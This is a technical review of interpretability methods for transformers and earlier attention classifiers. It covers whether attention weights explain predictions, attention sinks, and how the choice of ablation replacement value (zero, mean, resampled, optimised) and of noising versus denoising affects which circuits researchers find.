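In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to how Jain and Wallace had found their alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, separately for each text, so a trained model might never produce them. An average film review has 179 words and the model outputs only one number, so it is easy to find other weights that give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fairer alternative is a whole model trained to match the original's predictions across the dataset while using different attention weights. They trained such models and found different weights, though these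 were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

To test whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them, they also trained a simple network that processes each word without its context, and kept the weight on each word fixed. The scores are F1, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
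|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat the alternatives on three of the four tasks, so they reflect which words matter for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some tasks hardly need attention. Forcing the LSTM to weight every word equally lowered its F1 by less than 0.01 on both news datasets, so those datasets are poor tests of whether attention explains the model's predictions.

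The two sides were partly answering different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights can be a sensible guide to a text, even if a particular prediction would have been the same with other weights. Setting the weights by hand is a legitimate test of whether the prediction depended on them, and often it did not. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is stronger against the idea that hand-made weights are an equally good explanation.

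### Why mixing matters, in classifiers and transformers

One explanation for these results is that the recurrent network had already spread the evidence across all the words' vectors before the attention layer averaged them. In the extreme case, every word has the same vector h. Since the weights sum to 1, the average is then Σⱼ αⱼ h = h, so changing the weights cannot affect the prediction.

Both critical papers contain evidence for this. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. When Serrano and Smith took out the network before the attention layer, removing far fewer items changed the model's decisions, and attention weights ranked the items about as well as gradients did.

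Transformers also mix information in every layer. By the middle of the network, the stream at a position holds whatever earlier heads have moved there as well as its own token. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads attend from the final position to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues found that the more important signal these heads move is the position of the first "John", which earlier heads had written into the stream at the second one. The attention map suggests instead that they move the name.

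The 2019 figures do not apply to transformers, however. In the classifiers, all the information used for the output passed through a final attention layer, whereas a transformer has many heads per layer and a residual stream that carries information past all of them. Serrano and Smith listed multi-head attention and self-attention as untested. Even among the older models, according to the 2021 review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, later work found that attention weights agreed with other importance measures on tasks with two sequences but not on tasks with one.

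### Weighting by value norms

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed replacing the weight α with ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the vector that the head adds. They applied this to BERT, where the separator token that marks the end of a passage receives very large weights. The rank correlation between α and ‖f(x)‖ was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so larger weights on separators tended to multiply shorter vectors. By this measure, separators contributed little, which would explain an earlier finding that changing their weights barely affects BERT's predictions.

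The correction also reduced errors on a task with known answers. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the highest score. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights as the scores and 25.0% with norms.

A norm measures the size of the vector a head writes, but the model's output may not depend on that vector. A long vector may have no effect on the logit of "Mary" or "John", and two long vectors may cancel each other out.

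### Attention sinks

Many heads in language models put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt, whatever it is, much as BERT's heads do with separators. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found strong sinks in 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B.

A head's weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when the head has nothing useful to move. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why a position with a short value vector is a good place for it. The length of a weighted sum is at most the weighted sum of the lengths, so a head that attends mainly to short vectors adds little to the stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that this small contribution is useful because it slows the mixing of information between positions. The position needs no special meaning. In *The Structural Origin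 of Attention Sink* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues created sinks at arbitrary positions by changing the attention mask or increasing the variance of a chosen token's representation.

Sinks can badly distort averages. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how mean attention falls with distance. In Llama 3.2 1B, tokens 100 positions back seemed to receive 3.7 times as much attention as tokens 5 positions back, because their sampling landed on the first token at exactly that distance, so they excluded that distance. Leaving the first token out of a map doesn't always solve the problem. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found sinks at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that looked like ordinary tokens until layer 22.

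Norm weighting shrinks a sink without necessarily removing it. In the models that *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examined, the sink's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. If it is 5 times shorter and receives a weight of 0.9, its contribution is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 times the length of a typical value vector. The other positions share the remaining weight of 0.1, so if their value vectors are of typical length, they contribute at most 0.1 in total. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's contribution as a bias shared by all positions, and reports that rotating head outputs towards it improved performance. A sink may therefore carry little information about the prompt and still matter to the computation.

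Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested twelve criteria for finding inactive heads in 14 models by setting the selected heads' outputs to zero during a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads, chosen separately for each input, and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. For most models, the best criterion was the norm of a head's output relative to others in its layer. Looking only for heavy attention weight on the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

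### Attention maps against interventions in recent work

Recent studies that compare attention maps with interventions mostly find a poor match, though some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The clearest comparison is a small one in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies a transformer trained on a number-theory task with inputs indexed by whole numbers. The heads attended most to positions 11 and 13. Activation patching ranked position 31 first, although it received almost no attention, and position 11 was not in the top ten. The map correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions matter in general, but not which ones.

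*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compares attention over medical images with the effect of altering parts of the image. For three versions of the model MedGemma, the correlations between the two were between 0.05 and 0.06 on one dataset. The paper also tested attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of successive layers to correct for mixing, but it did worse, with a negative correlation. However, these models barely responded when the researchers masked random parts of the image, so there was little causal effect for any map to match.

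An attention head can have concentrated attention without being important. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes two first-layer heads with almost equally concentrated attention in a transformer for tabular data. Ablating one had a large effect, but ablating the other did not.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two ways of selecting heads in 12 language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They selected "induction heads" by attention pattern, looking for heads that, in a repeated random sequence, attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. They selected "function vector heads" by intervention, measuring how much each head's average output restored the right answer in prompts with scrambled examples. They then removed the selected heads by replacing their outputs with averages,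 and tested whether the models could still learn a task from ten examples. Removing function vector heads hurt performance much more than removing induction heads, which, in models above a billion parameters, hurt about as little as removing random heads when the top function vector heads were left intact.

This comparison favours the heads chosen by intervention, because the researchers selected them for their effect on similar tasks. The attention pattern also identified heads that affect the model's predictions. In most of the larger models, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads on a different measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Earlier researchers had treated the two as measures of the same ability.

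Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights themselves by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. This raised the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B did not improve significantly, and gains and losses in OPT 1.3B roughly cancelled. They conclude that such tokens contribute through what their hidden states compute, not through the attention they receive. That conclusion is too strong, because the mean weight rose only from about 0.011 to at most 0.014, they verified the rise only at a distance of five tokens, and adding the same constant in every head could hide opposite effects in different heads.

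They also argue that attention failed to predict how well models retrieve a name from 80 tokens back, but their figures suggest that it did. At that distance, OPT 1.3B's attention had declined less than Llama 3.2 1B's (82% against 90%), and OPT picked the right name over three distractors more often (84.0% of trials against 58.5%). Two models are too few to establish whether attention predicts retrieval.

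### When to inspect attention

Attention maps are good for generating hypotheses about what a head does with little compute. *Thought Anchors* (2025) is a reasonable model to follow. It used attention maps to find heads in reasoning models that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, then ablated those heads. Accuracy fell more than it did after ablating random heads, which is evidence that the selected heads mattered.

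An attention map is not enough to rule out a position's influence, because the position's information may reach the output through another position or through a head that gives it a small weight but a long value vector. Attention weights may also be similar whether the model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. As the model answered, its average attention weight on that word in the instruction was 0.011 when it broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed.

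The test that should follow an attention map depends on the claim. To say what a head moves, the researcher has to examine f(x), as Wang and colleagues did with names. To say that the model's output depends on the head, the researcher has to overwrite the head's output, measure how much the model's output changes, and compare that with the effect of overwriting random heads. To say that the attention pattern matters, the researcher should change the attention weights and leave the value vectors alone.

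Inspecting attention weights takes one run per prompt and no training, but storing them can take a lot of space because their number grows with the square of the prompt's length. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so a prompt of 4,096 tokens produces about 8.6 billion weights. Researchers usually have to average or filter the weights before inspecting them, and averaging over heads can hide a single important head.

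## Removal: zero, mean, resampled and optimised replacement values

A researcher who removes a head's output must replace it with another value, because a transformer has no setting that means "this head is absent". Even a vector of zeros is an ordinary input to the later layers and can change what they compute.

An ablation overwrites a component with a value that carries no information about the current input. Many values fit this definition, and they can give very different estimates of how much the component matters.

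### The replacement values

Let a(x) be a component's activation on input x, and let M(x, r) be the model's output on x when the researcher overwrites that activation with r. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the damage as

Δ = E[L(M(X, r), M(X))]

The average is over inputs X from the task, and L is a loss that is zero when the two outputs match, such as the KL divergence. Δ, called the ablation loss gap, compares the ablated model's outputs with the intact model's rather than with the correct answers, so removing a component that caused mistakes also increases Δ.

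| Method | Replacement value r | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Zero is neutral for the later layers |
| Mean ablation | E[a(X′)], the average over a reference set | The average is a state the network can use |
| Resampling ablation, random input | a(X′), with X′ drawn independently of x | Wrong information does no more harm than missing information |
| Counterfactual ablation (resampling from a paired prompt) | a(π(x)), where π(x) is the counterfactual input for x | The paired prompt differs from x only in the feature of interest |
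| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant that minimises Δ | The best constant removes information without switching on anything new |

Some researchers combine these. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used the mean over their counterfactual prompts with three different names.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, random resampling and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial, because the counterfactual input π(x) shares most of its words with x, and the activation from π(x) can contain information about those words.

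A carelessly computed mean can also leak information. IOI prompts differ in length, so if only one prompt reaches a given position, the mean at that position is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, and the next layer computes that number's distance from 5. The distance is 1 either way, so an ablation that removed only information about the input would not change the output.

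Suppose a component outputs 4 or 6 equally often, and the network computes |x − 5| from that output x, so the true result is always 1. Zero ablation gives |0 − 5| = 5. Mean ablation replaces x with 5, which gives 0. Resampling replaces x with either 4 or 6, and both give the correct result, 1. The mean fails here because the component never outputs 5. Activations in real networks can also cluster around two values. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) shows a neuron like this in the language model RoBERTa, and neither of its two values is zero.

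If the next layer instead copies its input, the true output is 4 or 6, so the component's information matters. Mean ablation always outputs 5, which is off by 1, so its expected squared error is 1. Resampling is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its expected squared error is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. For any copied number, the expected squared error equals the number's variance under mean ablation and twice that variance under resampling.

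| Expected squared error | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next layer computes the distance from 5 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 (either 4 or 6) |
| Next layer copies its input | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 (the mean, 5) |

Resampling does better in the first row, and the mean does better in the second. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant whenever the rest of the network is linear in the activation and the loss is squared distance. Copying meets the linearity condition, but computing the distance from 5 does not.

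*Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 forum post on testing interpretability hypotheses, argues for resampling in general, partly because zeros and means can lie outside the range of activations the network produces, as in the first row. Their effect on performance can then be arbitrary. Suppose a model happens to predict larger numbers when an unimportant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation will seem to hurt performance on data where the model already guesses too high, and to improve it where the model guesses too low.

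*Causal scrubbing* also argues that replacing a module's output with a constant removes variation that the model may depend on. In its example, a model trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) normally relies on module M2 but falls back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. Zero ablation therefore makes M2 look irrelevant, while resampling lowers performance. Zero ablation correctly indicates that the model can do without M2, and resampling that it normally uses M2. But the size of the drop under resampling is hard to interpret, because the model both loses what M2 provided and acts on wrong information from it.

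### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson separate these two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later layers needed. Spoofing is the harm done by information the replacement inserts. This information may make the model treat x like some other input. It may also conflict with what the remaining components carry and put the later layers in a state that never arose in training.

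Suppose a model sees only two inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on the first and (0, 1) on the second. If the component's information is removed, a sensible output is (0.5, 0.5), and the KL divergence from the original output is log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the model gives the right answer a probability of zero, so spoofing raises the divergence from log 2 to infinity.

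Every total ablation deletes everything the component carries about the input. If two of them do different amounts of damage, the difference must come from spoofing, so the least damaging one is the best estimate of deletion alone. Li and Janson prove that an optimised constant is always the least damaging. Let g(r) be the expected loss when the researcher writes in the constant r:

g(r) = E[L(M(X, r), M(X))]

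The optimal constant a* minimises g. Any total ablation draws its replacement R from some distribution that does not depend on X. Knowing that R took the value r therefore says nothing about which input the model received, and the expected loss in that case is just g(r). Averaging over R gives

Δ = E[g(R)] ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt

because an average cannot be lower than the minimum. Zero and mean ablation are the special cases in which R never varies. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on x.

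There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson estimate it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They compare the methods on the IOI task for all 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling, random input | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
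| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing zero with the optimal constant removes almost 90% of the damage caused by zero ablation. Under Li and Janson's definitions, that share of the damage is spoofing. Mean ablation, which also uses a constant, does about three times as much damage as the optimal value.

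Li and Janson compute rank correlations against counterfactual ablation because its paired prompts share most of their words, which limits spoofing. Optimal ablation agrees with it best and zero ablation worst. But counterfactual ablation also inserts information, here other names, so agreement with it is only partial evidence of accuracy. The median also understates the difference between counterfactual and optimal ablation. The average counterfactual gap is over eight times the average optimal gap, so it must be far larger for some components.

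### The objection to an optimised constant

The optimised constant may be a value that the component never produces, because gradient descent selects it only for keeping the output intact. The constant may preserve the output by activating another part of the network. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring in mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task.

Suppose a component outputs 0 or 1 depending on the input. The next layer copies any value below 2, but if the value is 2 or more, it copies the output of a backup component instead. On ordinary inputs, the model relies entirely on the first component. Replacing that component's output with the constant 2 switches on the backup, so the model's output stays correct and the optimal loss gap is zero. Zero, mean and resampling ablation would all increase the loss, because their replacement values stay below 2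 and never switch on the backup.

Li and Janson reply that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. This reply is weak because language models do contain such redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, a later one could partly compensate. Li and Janson argue more convincingly that nearly every internal intervention creates an unnatural combination of activations, because one neuron's value is usually almost predictable from the others in its layer. The same objection therefore applies to the alternatives.

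The objection matters most when the optimal gap is small. A small gap means that the model could perform nearly as well without the component's information if it received a suitable constant, but not that it ordinarily works without that information. A large gap is more informative, because no constant could make up for what the component provided. Some spoofing may remain, since a component that normally gives exact information may have no value that works as "unknown".

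### When zero is neutral

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model" and therefore repeats its main experiments with mean replacement values. How much the choice between zero and the mean matters depends on where a component's activations normally lie.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation of the 1% of units most closely linked to a grammatical rule. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in these models are close to zero, so both methods insert nearly the same values. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Much of the ablation literature, including the IOI work, studies GPT-2, so those results may be unusually sensitive to the choice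 between zero and mean ablation.

Pochinkov and colleagues found that most attention neurons have activations centred on zero, with a minority centred elsewhere. They proposed another constant replacement value, the neuron's most common activation, which they call the peak. They tested several models by overwriting a random half of the attention neurons in each. In Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Resampling lowered it much further, to between 17.9% and 27.0%, but the resampled activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, and these unusual inputs may have caused part of the damage. No constant was best in every test, as zero did better than the peak when the researchers overwrote 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa.

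Large effects often remain when the replacement value changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the data. Removing five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that its method for finding backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit gives stable rankings with zeros, means, resampled activations and random values with a matching mean and variance.

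Small effects are less robust to the choice of replacement value. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the band of inputs the researchers had extracted them from. This advantage was significant in every model under resampling (p ≤ 0.028) but in none under mean ablation, and it reversed in two models under zero ablation. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation.

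Replacing activations with zeros can disrupt a model's prediction less than resampling them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) replaced everything outside a circuit and found that the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled activations. Zeros also remove the components that push against the answer, so the answer's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. The higher survival rate is therefore poor evidence that the circuit is complete.

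### The replacement value fixes the question

The replacement value can be a source of error, but it also determines what counts as part of the mechanism. Two researchers who choose different but reasonable values can therefore find different circuits that are both correct.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate this on a transformer whose algorithm is known in advance because it was made with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights. Their X-Proportion model takes a string and outputs, at each position, the proportion of previous characters that are "x". It has two layers with one attention head each, but uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head.

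One connection runs directly from the input to that second head. According to the program, the model uses this connection only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in every string, so if the researcher overwrites the connection with its value from another string, the head still receives the right positions and nothing changes. Overwriting it with zeros removes the positions, so the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

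This difference made an earlier comparison of three automatic circuit-finding methods misleading. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but they were scored against the connections that matter under zero ablation, so they appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on individual connections and scored all three against the connections that matter under resampling. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

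Which key is correct depends on whether the researcher counts working out the positions as part of the task. Replacing activations with means or resampled values generally removes the information that varies across the reference set and keeps what is constant. On IOI prompts, the constant part includes the grammar of the sentence and the fact that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to find the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to find the one that determines which name. Zero ablation results need careful interpretation, since a component can seem important just because zero is an unusual value for it.

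The second recommendation needs to specify a reference set. A commenter on *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, said that a mean over ordinary web text should work just as well as zero for the first purpose. Few positions in web text call for a name, so that mean would not preserve the expectation of a name. The reply accepted that the original wording was imprecise.

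### Whether the mean is a cheap stand-in for resampling

A commenter in the same discussion asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation to resampling. An author answered that resampling costs no more, since both methods just replace some activations, and that a resampled activation biases the model towards one particular wrong output. The commenter then explained that the comparison was with a more expensive procedure, which runs the model with every possible replacement and averages the outputs. If f(r) is the output with replacement r, the quantities are:

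- mean ablation: f(E[R])
- a single resampled run: f(R)
- the full average: E[f(R)]

On this view, mean ablation and a single resampled run are both ways to approximate the full average with less computation. McGrath and colleagues similarly distinguish averaging the activations, as mean ablation does, from averaging their effects, as resampling does.

The mean is a good approximation to the full average when the rest of the network is close to linear in the activation, but otherwise it measures a different quantity. In the worked example, both give 5 if the next layer copies its input. If the layer computes the distance from 5, the mean gives 0 and the full average gives 1, and estimating the mean from more samples would not close the gap.

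The result of resampling can also depend on whether a researcher averages the outputs before scoring them or scores each run and then averages the scores. With the copying layer, the average resampled output is 5, which has an expected squared error of 1, while scoring each run first gives 2. The order can change squared error and KL divergence, so researchers who resample should report which order they used. It doesn't change the logit difference, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

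Resampling well also takes more than one run. McGrath and colleagues took activations from 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied substantially from prompt to prompt. The average over all 15 removed the ablated layer's direct effect almost completely.

### Controls for the size of the change

A drop in performance after an ablation does not alone show that the component's information mattered. The code may have overwritten the wrong thing, or any change of that size may harm the network's performance.

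Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small zeroed the wrong values. GPT-2 concatenates the outputs of a layer's 12 heads and multiplies them by one matrix, which mixes them before they enter the residual stream. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, when each slice already contained contributions from every head. Huang compared it with a corrected version that zeroes the slice before the multiplication. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

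With the corrected code, Huang looked for heads that help the model copy a word from an earlier sequence. Removing the five heads that mattered most on 100 examples lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 on 100 new ones. Removing random heads lowered it by 0.029, and removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.051. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five. This is good evidence that the heads matter for copying, but not that they are specialised for it. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic prompts by only 0.139, a margin that about 8% of random sets matched (p = 0.078). In a larger run, the evidence for specialisation was weaker still (p = 0.274).

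Random heads are an imperfect control, because removing them may change the residual stream by a different amount. Replacing an activation a(x) with its mean ā adds the vector d = ā − a(x) to the stream. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia compare this with a vector of the same length that has no relation to what the component computed. They obtain it by shuffling the entries of d in a fixed order. If d is (3, −4), for example, the shuffled vector is (−4, 3), and both have length 5. A second version flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, which might give (3, 4). They define

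content effect = accuracy under the size-matched change − accuracy under the real ablation

A positive value means that the real ablation did more damage than an unrelated change of the same size at the same place. They tested five image classifiers on 50,000 images, with ten shuffles for each block. These are the results for the smallest of the three MambaVision models and for the two models that use only attention:

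| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | Largest content effect, either sign (points) | Content effects relative to damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, mixes attention with Mamba blocks | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T, attention only | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small, attention only | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

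In MambaVision-T, the unrelated changes did nearly the same damage as the real ablations, with an average difference of only 0.016 points. A researcher who looked only at the real ablations might have ranked the blocks by importance, but that ranking would mostly have reflected how fragile the network is at each position. The last column shows the size of the content effects relative to the damage. It is 0 when the unrelated changes reproduce all of the damage and 1 when the content effects are as large as the damage. By this measure, though, MambaVision-T resembles Swin-T. Its content effects are small in points partly because removing any one block does little damage.

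The shuffled vector isn't neutral either. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Shuffling can move large values into entries that are normally small, so this result does not show that the layer's content is useless. Flipping signs keeps every entry's size, which avoids this problem, but it leaves about half the entries the same as in the real ablation, so it is a weaker control.

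Testing one block at a time can also miss content that several blocks carry together. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T at once lowered performance by 20.6 points, while shuffling their changes but keeping the alignment between the blocks lowered it by 7.8 points.

Kousar and Zia also tried resampling from other images, which did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none. This fits the copying example, where resampling doubled the expected squared error. Resampling typically moves the activation √2 times as far as mean ablation does, so some extra damage is likely even if the resampled content is harmless.

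*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It compares removing chosen features from the residual stream with removing random sets of other features. Each random set has enough features that the vector removed is about as long as the one removed for the chosen features, which separates the effect of which features are removed from the effect of how much is removed.

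### Choosing a replacement value

Replacing a component's activations with zero suits questions about everything the component contributes, including the part that never changes. The clearest example is whether the component could be deleted from the model. For other questions, the researcher should first check that the activations centre on zero. Dropout makes zero a more reasonable choice because later layers have been trained with some inputs missing, but Li and Janson point out that it also encourages the model to spread the same computation over many components.

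Mean replacement suits questions about what varies across a stated set of prompts, provided the later computation is roughly linear. The mean also has to be taken over enough prompts. Miller and colleagues suggest in their forum post that an average over only a few is noisy enough to push the model towards particular wrong answers.

Resampling from random inputs is a demanding test of the claim that a component's information does not matter, because both deletion and spoofing can cause damage. If the output hardly changes over many samples, the claim is well supported. Optimal ablation is a better test of the opposite claim, that the model needs the information, because it replaces the component's value with the constant that does the least damage. If resampling does a lot of damage and the optimal constant does little, the model probably responds to the component but does not need it to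 perform well.

Counterfactual ablation is the best choice for a specific feature, such as which name repeats, when the two prompts match word for word everywhere else. Many questions don't allow such a match. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so the researcher would overwrite the activation at "city" with the one at "a". The same problem affects random resampling when sentences differ in structure, which helps explain why it does so much damage on the 15 IOI templates.

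Zero ablation needs no preparation. Mean ablation needs one pass over the reference set, and resampling needs several runs for each prompt. Optimal ablation needs separate training for each component, and new training whenever the researcher changes which components to ablate together. If a researcher can run only two methods, mean ablation and resampling from the same reference set are a useful pair, because different results often point to a nonlinear response in the later layers or to harm from wrong information.

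## Necessity and sufficiency when components back each other up

All the ablations described so far overwrite an activation in the clean run and measure how much the output changes. If another component can supply the same information, the output may hardly change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the ablated component was irrelevant. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run can avoid this mistake, but it misses other components.

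### Noising and denoising

Noising, also called counterfactual ablation, replaces a component's activation in the clean run with its activation from the counterfactual run. If this breaks the behaviour, the component was necessary for it. Denoising puts the component's clean activation into the counterfactual run. If this restores the behaviour, the component was sufficient for it. Both conclusions depend on the state of the rest of the network, which starts out clean in noising and counterfactual in denoising.

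Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that combines two others, A and B, through an AND gate or an OR gate. Suppose A and B are both on (1) in the clean run and both off (0) in the counterfactual run. Noising A turns it off while B stays on, and denoising A turns it on while B stays off. Either way, the gate has exactly one input on, but noising compares the result with the clean output and denoising compares it with the counterfactual output.

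| C computes | Clean output | Output with one input on | Counterfactual output | Effect of noising one input | Effect of denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising identifies both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. The two methods agree only when the inputs' effects add. The OR result holds only if both inputs are on in the clean run. If only A is on, noising A switches the output off because B is off and cannot substitute for it.

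Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for the disagreement. Let Y(m, r) be the output when the component has its activation from input m and the rest of the network runs on input r, with c for clean and k for counterfactual. Then

noising effect − denoising effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k) − Y(k, c) + Y(k, k)

They call this quantity the interaction. It is 1 for an input of the AND gate, −1 for an input of the OR gate and 0 for the sum.

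### Why neither direction finds the whole circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The counterfactual prompts are random words.

Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word vectors, since breaking any of them breaks the completion, but denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel", but the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron fixes the completion because its clean activation contains the result of every earlier step. A successful denoising experiment can therefore identify a point that the information passes through and miss the components that computed it.

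Noising has the opposite weakness. If the model had two such neurons and either was enough, noising them one at a time would find neither. Search algorithms that remove components one after another would remove whichever neuron they tested first, because the output is preserved without it, and then keep the other because it has become necessary. The circuit they report therefore depends on the order of the search.

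Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, search for connections with both noising and denoising, then compare the results. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, part of an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. In GPT-2 small, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates represent backups. However, the labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more, some additive connections will be mislabeled as parts of AND gates, so they kept about the same number of connections in each search.

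### The two directions in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both directions, using 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts whose counterfactuals contained three different names.

| Heads | Rank by noising | Rank by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), a Name Mover Head | 12 | 1 |
| Four backup heads that behave like Name Mover Heads | 15 to 128 | 4 to 12 |
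| Nine earlier heads that help detect the repeated name | 2 to 26 | 19 to 139 |

Restoring L9H9 in the counterfactual run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowered it by only 0.294. A researcher who used only noising would therefore greatly underestimate what this head can do. Denoising is not enough on its own either, because it would miss nearly all the heads that detect the repetition. Their signal is useful only when other parts of the circuit are also in their clean state.

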